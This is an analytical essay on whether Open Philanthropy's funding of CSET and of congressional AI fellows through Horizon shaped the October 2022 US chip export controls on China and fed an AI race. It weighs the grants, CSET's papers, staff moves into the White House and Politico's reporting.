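# Effective altruist funding, the AI safety community and US hawkishness towards China

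## The funders, the think tank and the accusation

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, usually with money or careers. Much of its giving goes to global health, but some members prioritize catastrophic risks from advanced AI, often because they accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Critics often call anyone in EA who works on AI a "longtermist". The AI safety community (the researchers, advocates and funders who work mainly on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI) partly overlaps with EA.

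Since 2023 critics have accused effective altruists and the AI safety community of helping to turn Washington against China. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), an early example from the socialist magazine, called longtermists "key players" in President Joe Biden's decision of October 2022 to restrict semiconductor exports to China. The same writer went further in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), saying the restrictions "gave every indication" that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had steered them. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, was funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. If the accusation is right, it is awkward for the movement, because people who warn that a race to build AI could end in disaster would have helped to start one.

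More recently EA has faced nearly the opposite charge. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that senior figures in the Trump administration targeted the movement in September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, described their complaint as being that EA promotes AI "doom". A month later Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleged a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. The two charges can both be true, since someone could want to hold China back and also slow American companies down. But they are in tension, so it helps to know what the money was for.

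### Why a foundation worried about AI paid for security research

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, after almost everything in dispute here had happened. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

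The foundation started funding AI safety in 2015. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that a year later it put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. It used the term to mean software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If such software was coming, government policy on it would matter a great deal, and few other donors were funding people to think about that policy.

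Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's grants on AI policy, explained the approach in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. His model was a task force on the nuclear weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union, which the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded in 1991. Ash Carter and his co-authors took its report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting that Carnegie's president had arranged, and Carter stayed behind to help draft the law that created the Nunn-Lugar programme. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,616 warheads. Muehlhauser added in a footnote that he was not likening AI to loose nuclear weapons or calling for urgent arms control. He admired the way a fairly small grant could pay for expert research that reached the right legislators at the right moment, so the foundation never hid that it hoped to influence policy.

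It was much less sure which policies to want. Muehlhauser called the difficulty "sign uncertainty": for many goals he could not tell whether success would do good or harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might hand an advantage to states with lower safety standards. Speeding AI up might make politics less zero-sum, or it might leave too little time to prepare. He gave the arithmetic for a $1 million grant:

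- With a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, the grant has an expected value of 40 units.
- Add a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and keep the 40% chance of benefit, and the expected value falls to 20.

Paying for better advice must have looked like a way around this problem, because the funder doesn't need to know the right answer in advance. Muehlhauser listed training and advice for governments among his priorities, especially on "great power technology competition", and gave CSET as an example. In his terms, the critics argue that this grant had a negative sign, meaning that it did more harm than good.

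The foundation had thought about that danger, at least in general. *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy's public write-up of the first grant, endorsed an argument by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, whose report *Technology Roulette* the foundation had helped to publicise. Danzig thought security officials focused too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. In a passage that Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* quotes, he compared pursuing it to loading more bullets into more revolvers held to humanity's head. Open Philanthropy named arms-race dynamics among the risks it feared and wrote that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make them much worse. It hoped that better-informed policymakers in Washington would be less inclined to pursue superiority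 in that way.

That is nearly the opposite of what the critics allege. It is good evidence of the funder's motive, though CSET's staff reviewed the write-up before publication, and a grantee may not do what its funder hoped.

### The grants to CSET

CSET opened in 2019 under Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its founding team came largely from intelligence, defence and academic security studies, and included one former Open Philanthropy analyst, Helen Toner. The foundation made four grants to it in its first years:

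| Date | Amount | Term | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | 5 years | To launch CSET, with an initial focus on security and AI |
| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | not stated | General support, particularly for work on security and AI |
| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | 3 years | General support, particularly for work on security and AI |
| August 2021 or later | $3,330,000 | 3 years | A study of dual-use research in the biosciences |

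Open Philanthropy said the January 2021 grant was meant "to augment our original support". Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* describes the later, larger grant in much the same way.

Other totals have been published. CSET announced that its main funder had raised its grant by $42 million, taking total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. The foundation's records show no single grant of $42 million. The most likely explanation is that CSET added the August 2021 grant to the biosecurity grant that Open Philanthropy made under a separate programme, for a sum of $42.25 million. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, called the $42 million CSET's third round of funding, which is consistent with this explanation. A press total of $97 million probably adds the $42 million to the founding $55 million and omits the $8 million from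 January 2021. The four grants total $105.25 million, of which $101.92 million came under the foundation's AI programme.

The public record shows no other donor giving on that scale. CSET also thanked the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, the Public Interest Technology University Network and Georgetown. The Hewlett Foundation's grant record *Georgetown University* lists $275,000 for one year of support in October 2024.

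Open Philanthropy published its doubts along with the first grant:

- Advanced AI was so poorly understood that it might be too early for anyone to give policymakers useful advice.
- Drawing attention to AI and security might bring on heavy government involvement, and especially regulation, before it could do any good.
- The case leaned on Matheny, and if he left, the foundation "would need to reconsider" its support.
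- Any new organisation would run into trouble that nobody had foreseen.

Matheny did leave. Dewey Murdick was director when CSET announced the $42 million, so whatever reconsidering took place, the money continued.

In listing its reservations, the foundation did not consider that a think tank full of security specialists, writing for security officials about "countries of interest", might itself intensify the contest with China. A few paragraphs earlier, it had described that contest as a danger, but one that CSET would help to reduce. It was more worried about overregulation. In hindsight, the risk of intensifying the contest looks like the reservation most worth having, whatever one concludes about CSET's actual role.

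### What the October 2022 controls restricted

Export controls are government rules that forbid or license the sale of specified goods and technology abroad. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced new controls on exports to China in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).

They restricted finished chips. A seller now needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, and officials would presume against granting it. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the rule applied to chips that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition was meant to catch chips built to work together by the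 thousand in data centres, where companies train large AI models, and to spare the fast chips in game consoles. The rule covered every buyer in China, civilian or military, and also applied to foreign manufacturers that relied on American technology.

They also restricted the means of making chips. Chinese-owned factories would generally no longer get American equipment for producing advanced memory or advanced processors (roughly, those of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or more advanced). The bureau would judge applications from foreign-owned factories in China case by case. It also restricted components that China might use to build such equipment itself, and required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before helping advanced Chinese factories. The licence rule hurt those factories immediately because many of their machines need servicing every couple of days.

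*Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (Sheehan, 2022) describes a long argument in Washington over whether to damage China's capabilities now or keep leverage over it for later. As long as Chinese designers could have their chips made in Taiwan, they had little reason to use weaker factories at home, and those factories in turn preferred foreign machines to Chinese ones. Selling to China kept it dependent. A ban on chips alone would push Chinese firms to do business with each other and might, over a decade, give China a complete industry of its own. By also restricting equipment, components and expertise, the US bet that it could prevent this. Someone could therefore consistently support strict limits on equipment and oppose the ban on chips, so evidence that they argued for one is not evidence that they argued for the other.

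The controls on equipment and on finished chips also have different histories. Restrictions on equipment date from 2018, before CSET existed, when the US government persuaded the Dutch not to license sales of ASML's most advanced machines to Chinese factories. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* credits the equipment limits with keeping China a marginal producer of AI chips, and cites an official US estimate that Huawei would make only 200,000 of them in 2025. The ban on finished chips proved easier to trade away. In August 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, as Fortune (2025) reported.

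### Hawks and racers

A China hawk is someone who favours confronting or constraining China over accommodating it. Race framing means describing AI development as a contest with China that the United States must win. The two often appear together, as they did in the official case for the controls. The bureau's announcement focused on weapons, surveillance and human rights abuses. But according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), officials at a briefing six days later tied the rules to a remark by Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, that the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

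Chip controls can widen the American lead in AI by slowing Chinese developers. They give American laboratories no extra chips, and they reduce American chipmakers' sales. Someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous might support the controls in order to have fewer developers at the frontier, or to give the leading developers enough of a lead to be careful, though those developers might not use it for that. Conversely, a company can want American AI to advance as fast as possible and still lobby to sell chips to China.

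The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* observes that hawks and effective altruists both tend to favour export controls. This does not tell us much, because they may want the controls for different purposes.

Open Philanthropy is hard to classify. It gave $101,187 for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on ways to prevent military AI from causing a conflict by miscalculation, and filed the grant under the same AI programme as its funding for CSET. It also supported a project to strengthen the enforcement of chip controls, which the Institute for Security and Technology, IST (2025), launched in May 2025. By the time Berger and Oehlsen wrote, the foundation thought it "very important for democracies to maintain their competitive advantage in AI". This view about who should lead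 accepts much of the race framing, but it does not call for faster AI development.

### Three claims in one

The accusation is really three claims, and the evidence for one does little for the others.

1. **The money bought influence.** The payments are on record, and influence was their declared purpose. CSET itself presented the $42 million as a vote of confidence in its "policy outcomes". The foundation also provided the seed money for the Horizon fellowship, which places technology policy staff in Washington. What needs showing is that officials thought or acted differently as a result, and that the funder's views, rather than the researchers' own, were what reached them.
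2. **The influence produced the controls.** This is a claim about cause. It requires more than former CSET staff in the right offices, since the government had been tightening restrictions since 2018 and had reasons of its own to continue. Jacobin's phrase "gave every indication" marks an inference, and the test is whether the rules would have looked different, or come later, without CSET.
3. **The controls, and the arguments for them, fed a race.** Here the question is whether developers in either country went faster, or took less care, for fear of the other. Controls could have that effect even if none of their supporters wanted it, for instance if Beijing responded by pouring money into its own chips and models. They could also leave China too far behind to press the leaders. Telling Washington that it must win is a separate way of feeding a race, open to people who had no hand in export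 policy at all.

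## CSET and the chip export controls of October 2022

The case that effective altruist influence produced the October 2022 controls begins with a few short papers and some testimony to Congress. Between 2019 and early 2021, CSET researchers argued that the United States should use export controls to keep China from making its own advanced chips. Several of them were soon working on export controls in the White House.

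### What the researchers proposed

Ben Buchanan, who taught at Georgetown and was a senior fellow at CSET, gave the basic reasoning to the Senate Banking Committee in July 2019. In *Export Control Reform Implementation*, Buchanan (2019) explained that machine learning needs data, algorithms and computing power. Export controls could do little about the first two, because companies guard their data and researchers post their algorithms online. Computing power comes from physical machines, which are easier to stop at a border. He thought that if export controls were any use for managing AI, they would apply to this hardware and probably also to the equipment that makes AI chips. In his view, they would work only if allies joined in.

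Carrick Flynn (2020) went through the options in more detail in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*. He advised against new controls on general AI software, most of which was already free online. He thought chipmaking equipment was the best target. Companies in a few democracies made nearly all of it, and the machines were too large, rare and complicated to steal or copy easily. One firm made the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon, a few dozen a year at $116 million each.

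Flynn opposed broad controls on the chips themselves, at least until the equipment controls were in place. He gave the example of the TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. When the US government stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, China used its own. The machine became the fastest in the world and held the title for two years, and Chinese chip designers got the experience and the hundreds of millions of dollars that would have gone to Intel.

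The fullest version came two months later from Flynn and Saif Khan, a CSET researcher who specialized in semiconductors. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, argued roughly as follows:

- The United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment, and China made about 2% of it.
- If the three refused to sell China the important machines, its existing ones would gradually wear out. China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% after adjusting for quality.
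- China would then have to buy its best chips from democracies, which could refuse to supply its military and its surveillance agencies.
- The democracies should keep selling chips for peaceful commercial use, because otherwise China would have more reason to build an industry of its own.

Khan and Flynn wrote that the plan would effectively end China's hope of competing in advanced chip production "for the foreseeable future". But the plan depended on China continuing to buy foreign chips.

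Tarun Chhabra, another CSET researcher, co-wrote *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020), a broader paper on working with allies. In one of its ten proposals, headed "Exploit hardware chokepoints", the paper again recommended controls on equipment, and said that the United States, Taiwan and South Korea should then agree on the terms for selling China advanced AI chips.

Congress received similar advice. In September 2020, Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, called for multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment in testimony to the House Budget Committee titled *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, & the Workforce*. The following March, Khan (2021) asked senators in *Advancing Effective U.S. Policy for Strategic Competition with China* to tighten the equipment controls and to keep American technology from human rights abusers such as Chinese surveillance companies.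 He also told them to look for ways to work with China "to build confidence and avoid races to the bottom".

### From CSET to the White House

The best account of what happened next is The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), for which the magazine interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials. Flynn does not appear among those who joined the administration, and he later ran for Congress and lost. The other four did join, as did Chris McGuire, who had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress.

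| Person | Before joining | In the Biden administration |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director of CSET; member of the AI commission | Deputy director for national security at the White House science office, 2021–22 |
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET researcher | National Security Council |
| Saif Khan | CSET research fellow | Director for technology and national security, National Security Council, from April 2021 |
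| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown teacher and CSET fellow | Several White House posts, including special adviser on AI |
| Chris McGuire | Research lead at the AI commission | White House staff |

Work on equipment controls began during the presidential transition. With the backing of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, the group turned its ideas into a plan to limit China's supply. The plan was then extended to AI chips using the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington restrict goods made abroad with American technology. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect, because he got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. President Biden asked for narrow controls and had approved them by early 2022.

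Buchanan tells a similar story in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025. He describes a small group that arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power mattered, and a national security adviser who "gave us a lot of rope". In one meeting, someone told him that he had worked out the theory but this was practice. Buchanan says many of them had indeed done so, in 2019 and 2020.

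People may exaggerate their own part in a policy they are proud of, but Gregory Allen, a chip policy expert at CSIS, also told The Wire China that CSET and the AI commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on this question. CSET's people and ideas therefore seem to have mattered.

### Where the rule departed from the papers

The October 2022 rule was milder on equipment than Khan and Flynn had recommended. They had wanted to refuse China any machine for printing circuits at 45 nanometres or below, whereas the rule was aimed at factories making much more advanced chips. The rule was much harsher on finished chips, since it also cut off the ordinary companies that Khan and Flynn wanted to keep as customers.

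Washington also acted before its allies had agreed. CSET's papers had insisted on joint action, but the Dutch and the Japanese agreed only in January 2023. By then American officials had used the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign companies from selling China AI chips. This was the strictest part of the policy, and CSET's papers had advised against it. Officials had not used the rule for a blanket ban on foreign equipment, which Buchanan told ChinaTalk would have been more aggressive.

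The change is partly defensible, because Flynn's main warning was about controlling chips while leaving equipment alone, and the 2022 rule restricted both. But Khan and Flynn had advised selling chips to China even after the equipment controls were in place, so the rule went against their plan.

It is less clear why the policy changed. Advances in AI may have changed the researchers' minds. OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, a month after Khan and Flynn's paper, and Buchanan says it helped convince him and others who later joined the administration that computing power was decisive. But Khan was still asking only for equipment controls and targeted limits in March 2021, ten months after GPT-3 and a month before he joined the National Security Council. If he changed his mind, he probably did so in government. Buchanan may not have changed his, as he says he always favoured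 a "maximalist" policy. Another possible reason is Nvidia's H100, a much better chip that was about to enter full production in 2022. According to The Wire China, officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get it.

Helen Toner, who was CSET's interim executive director by 2025, thinks the shift in focus from equipment to chips was a mistake. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin's written summary of his September 2025 interview with her, she thinks the original case for equipment controls was sound because they create a real chokepoint, but policymakers turned their attention to chips and implemented the equipment controls badly. In her own words, there has been "very little agreement on what the goal of these export controls is". The papers from 2020 support her account, though CSET's leader would naturally want to distance it from a controversial policy.

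### Jacobin's argument

Jacob Davis wrote both of the Jacobin articles that blamed longtermists for the controls. He argues that people connected to longtermism called for export controls while at CSET or on the AI commission, then took jobs where they could write them. He adds that the official justification for the rules reads like a CSET paper.

Davis was right that CSET alumni held jobs that involved the export controls. In 2023 he had to infer this largely from their titles, reasoning for example that advice on export controls would have fallen within Matheny's duties, but officials have since confirmed that the alumni did this work. His later claim in Jacobin, that CSET seemed to have "carefully directed" the controls, goes further than the evidence. The alumni were working for Sullivan and the president by the time of the controls, and the chip ban went against what CSET had published.

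The similar wording is weaker evidence. The passage Davis picks out is about China using supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Khan and Flynn mentioned both, but so might almost anyone writing about chips and defence. If the shared language shows anything about motives, it suggests ordinary military worries rather than fear of runaway AI.

Some of the people in his account do not fit it well:

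- **Kevin Wolf.** Davis names Wolf and Khan as the most significant advocates of restrictions to come out of CSET, apart from Matheny. But Wolf ran export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, before CSET existed. He became a fellow there in February 2022, around the time that Biden approved the controls. CSET could not have been the source of his interest in export controls, and he arrived too late to have shaped the plan as a CSET researcher.
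- **Eric Schmidt.** Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the AI commission. Davis connects him to longtermism through his philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, and some effective altruists objected that worrying about AI does not make someone a longtermist. Others replied that Schmidt had spoken about extinction risk and that his organization had funded effective altruist groups. His public case for controls was a military one. FAI's *Eric Schmidt Warns Congress*, from a right-leaning think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that he wanted a lead of two generations in microelectronics and quotes a warning that a rival with better chips could win "in every domain of warfare".
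- **Tarun Chhabra.** Former officials give Chhabra much of the credit for the policy, and he had ties to mainstream foreign policy circles. A week before the rules came out he was explaining the administration's technology strategy at Brookings (2022), where he greeted his hosts as colleagues.

Matheny and Flynn are better examples. Both had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre of longtermist research, and Matheny had spoken publicly about AI as a threat to human survival. This is quite possibly why they cared about chips. The evidence for Khan is mostly that he worked at CSET and wrote with Flynn. The papers do not discuss extinction. That does not rule out a longtermist motive, since a longtermist might well use military arguments with a military audience, but it means that officials could accept the proposals without sharing, or even noticing, any such motive.

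CSET sometimes told Washington that China was weaker than people feared, which does not fit neatly with Davis's further charge that effective altruists present AI as a new arms race. Dewey Murdick, who succeeded Matheny, told senators that the United States still had "a large lead" in AI chips and algorithms (*Dewey Murdick's Testimony Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*). Khan and Flynn calculated that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had only 1.1% of the world's capacity for near-cutting-edge chips once they adjusted for quality, and thought even this was probably too high.

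But this kind of research does not make CSET a moderating influence in every respect. Khan and Flynn found that China had little prospect of making its own equipment. That finding could have supported leaving China alone, but they used it to argue for cutting China off. Khan took a more alarming tone in testimony a year later, when he warned that China would become the world's largest chip manufacturer if trends continued.

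### Would the controls have happened anyway?

The first Trump administration had already put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on a trade blacklist in 2019. This had little effect because suppliers could ship from outside the United States, so the administration used the foreign direct product rule to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from supplying Huawei. It also blacklisted SMIC, having earlier pressed the Dutch over ASML's machines. McGuire told The Wire China that the analysts saw a chokepoint and that Trump's officials "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools". But those measures targeted particular companies or machines. Banning the sale of AI chips to a whole country was a much bigger step, and Doug O'Laughlin, of the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, told the magazine that it was one of the biggest surprises of the 2022 rule.

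The idea of export controls also came from the AI commission, which recommended them in its 2021 report. Congress, not Open Philanthropy, created the commission, which makes it less likely that the idea would have disappeared without CSET. But the commission and CSET were not fully independent, because Matheny belonged to both.

The military reasons for restricting chips were even older. Washington was blocking processors for Chinese supercomputers years before CSET opened, as the TaihuLight case shows. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that officials justified the 2022 controls with nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and that the policy made sense without any assumption about AGI. His own conviction came from AI, which he saw as a matter of national power. Alan Estevez, who oversaw the controls at the Commerce Department, had a more commercial concern. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export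 Controls Work*, he describes a Chinese strategy of learning a technology, undercutting the market and then dominating that market.

Politicians of both parties were receptive too. Before Biden's commerce secretary took office, FAI's *The Biden Administration Must Answer China's Semiconductor Challenge*, written by conservatives, urged her to continue and extend Trump's policy. Republicans in Congress welcomed the October controls and then asked for more. Toner told Wiblin that "China bad" was one of the few things people could agree on, which made the controls easy to pass but also muddled, because people could support a policy that hurt China without being clear about its purpose.

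Finally, events in Taiwan affected the timing. After Nancy Pelosi visited in August 2022, China responded by launching missiles and holding military exercises, and US officials felt more urgency about a plan already well advanced.

### The money, the ideas and the decision

Open Philanthropy's money launched CSET and helped to produce the papers by giving the researchers time, colleagues and a respectable platform. There is no public evidence that the foundation asked for chip controls, and its stated hopes for CSET were at odds with them. It is responsible for backing these researchers, as any funder is, but that is different from choosing the policy.

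The researchers' influence is easiest to show in the controls on chipmaking equipment, which grew directly out of what they had written. But the government was already moving in that direction, so it would probably have tightened those controls somewhat without the researchers. The ban on AI chips was a sharper break with earlier policy, and it seems to have depended more on a few people in the White House who believed computing power was important. It cannot have come from CSET's published advice, which was to keep selling the chips.

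Sullivan and Biden made the decision. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that he had created a new directorate for technology and national security and regarded semiconductor controls as his responsibility. In a September 2022 speech, he replaced the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead with that of keeping the largest possible lead. Wolf, who had long experience of export policy, called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

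The most plausible effect of CSET's alumni is that the controls came earlier. Buchanan is proud that they came "before the whole world woke up" to AI, and ChatGPT was released less than two months later. Without the alumni, other officials might well have targeted the same chokepoint after ChatGPT's release, but Chinese companies would have had longer to buy H100s.

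## Foundation-funded staff in Washington and Politico's reporting

Ben Buchanan worked in the Biden White House while still employed by Georgetown, under a 1970 law that lets government agencies borrow outsiders. Congress has fellowships that work similarly, and Open Philanthropy funded some of them. Critics see these arrangements as a more direct route to influence than think tank papers, because the foundation helped pay people who advised officials every day.

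### How outsiders come to work in government

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency take on someone from a university, a state or local government, or an approved nonprofit. According to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the federal Office of Personnel Management, an assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. The agency and the home organization negotiate who pays, and the government may cover all, some or none of the cost. Donors may therefore be paying indirectly for some of these officials but not others.

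Borrowed staff answer to the agency they work in, and federal conflict-of-interest law forbids them to act on matters in which their home organization has a financial interest. They may run projects but not rate or discipline government employees. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a review by Congress's audit office, covered four agencies and found that every borrowed worker whose records it examined had an agency supervisor. The agencies also checked these workers' finances as they would for permanent staff. Central records, however, were poor. The Department of Energy told the auditors it had taken in 53 outsiders between late 2015 and June 2019, but the personnel office's database showed one.

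Politico and the Washington Examiner say the 1970 Act also covers congressional offices. OPM describes it as a programme for federal agencies, and Congress has its own rules for fellows. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars fellows from working on issues related to the interests of the organization that funds the fellowship. The supervising senator must ensure that the fellowship is mainly educational and must publicly report who pays the fellow and how much. The House Ethics Committee tells members not to give fellows duties that would benefit the fellows' sponsors.

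Enforcement of ethics rules for congressional fellows has been poor. In *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, checked the Senate fellows listed by one large scientific association for 2008 to 2018. Only 30% had filed both required forms. The House did not require disclosure. POGO also found a loophole that lets fellows paid by an intermediary name the intermediary, without anyone having to disclose who funds that intermediary.

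### What Politico reported in October 2023

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, one such intermediary, trains people with technical expertise, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Congress, government departments and think tanks (Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*). Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon made it nationally known with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). He reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows, mainly through Horizon, which the foundation had "effectively created" in 2022. The foundation had set aside nearly $3 million that year for the first cohort, and would not tell him how much it had spent since.

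Three of the fellows worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators whom the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied on most for AI legislation. Bordelon asked the congressional offices what their fellows did:

| Office | Response |
|---|---|
| Sen. Heinrich (Democrat) | The fellow worked under senior aides, and the senator decided policy |
| Sen. Rounds (Republican) | None |
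| Sen. Young (Republican) | The fellow specialized in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy |
| Sen. Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Would not say whether the fellow, who came from OpenAI, was helping with his plan to license AI companies |
| House Science Committee | The fellow worked under policy staff on priorities including innovation and American competitiveness |
| Senate Commerce Committee | The fellow worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, and later joined the staff |

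Other current or former fellows had gone to the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and to think tanks including CSET and RAND.

RAND, one of the oldest American think tanks, also received grants directly. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million for research on "potential risks from advanced AI", and in May another $10 million for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, who had become RAND's chief executive after leaving the White House, could spend both grants at his discretion. That April Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed contacts a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. He told them that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, that it was not a RAND report, and that they should keep it off the public internet. RAND told Bordelon that Alstott had wanted it kept private because it was unfinished.

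Bordelon then traced the foundation's links with two companies that licensing might protect from competitors:

- **OpenAI.** Its chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company, in 2016. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both companies.
- **Anthropic.** Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser was on its board, and Matheny had just joined a trust that helps to oversee it. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been the roommate of her brother Dario, who runs the company.

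Bordelon charged that this network was getting Washington to focus on the danger of a future AI catastrophe. Critics told him this focus could distract Congress from existing harms such as bias and misinformation, and lead to licensing rules that entrenched the leading companies. He did not allege that Open Philanthropy gave the fellows orders. His article does not mention China or export controls. It comes closest in two of the replies in the table, about American competitiveness and the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes chip factories in the United States.

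Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the investigation in a Fortune newsletter, wrote that the foundation was "covertly wielding influence". This summary left out some of Bordelon's findings. Bordelon had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website, though it was harder to find out who was paying for them.

### The conflict of interest

Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at POGO, told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws that might benefit its backers. He described the fellowship as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". POGO has also placed fellows in Congress, but it makes them agree not to work on anything that would benefit POGO.

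Stretton has a good case under the Senate's rule if Open Philanthropy counts as the funder and AI risk as one of its interests. It is less clear that the AI industry was behind this. The money came from a foundation, and its ties to two companies do not prove that it wanted to protect them. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare smaller ones. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the opposite, since only a few companies could afford to comply. Either way, one of Anthropic's founders had publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a scheme on Anthropic's behalf.

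David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about concealment. He thought using Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy, and compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy fellows through a nominally independent foundation. Whatever the intention, the disclosure rules did not reveal the original donor. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said it now operated independently but did not answer when asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner later reported that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, the year he said this.

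Zwetsloot also said that Horizon had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became a separate organization. Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, Open Philanthropy welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Such an invitation would tend to attract people who already agreed with the foundation, even without a formal test.

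RAND replied that it had strict guidelines to stop funders from influencing its analysis, and CSET claimed "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. Bordelon produced no evidence to contradict either of them. Two months later, he told a colleague in an interview, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), that as he understood it, Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond the area it wanted people to study. But he argued that with so much money going to one area, think tanks began to repeat each other and sceptics were reluctant to criticize a possible funder. This explanation of the money's influence seems more plausible than orders from the donor.

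Some testimony supports this claim, though it comes from biosecurity. In Bordelon's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (December 2023), Nancy Connell said her superiors at a Johns Hopkins health security centre had pressed researchers to emphasize catastrophic risks to win more Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated the foundation's support.

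### Where the China charge came from

Bordelon's later articles were mostly about domestic regulation. In December 2023 he reported that RAND staff had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI, including parts of the section that required developers of powerful models to report to the government. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* listed the policies that effective altruists and their allies were promoting: reporting rules, licensing, limits on openly released models, restrictions on combining AI with biotechnology, and a pause on giant experiments. The list did not include chip controls. In early 2024, *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* reported that two safety groups had registered their first lobbyists, with each group spending nearly $100,000 in three months.

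Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported that the safety groups were by then losing ground to an industry campaign led by IBM and Meta. Nvidia had joined the campaign, but the dispute was over regulating advanced models in the US.

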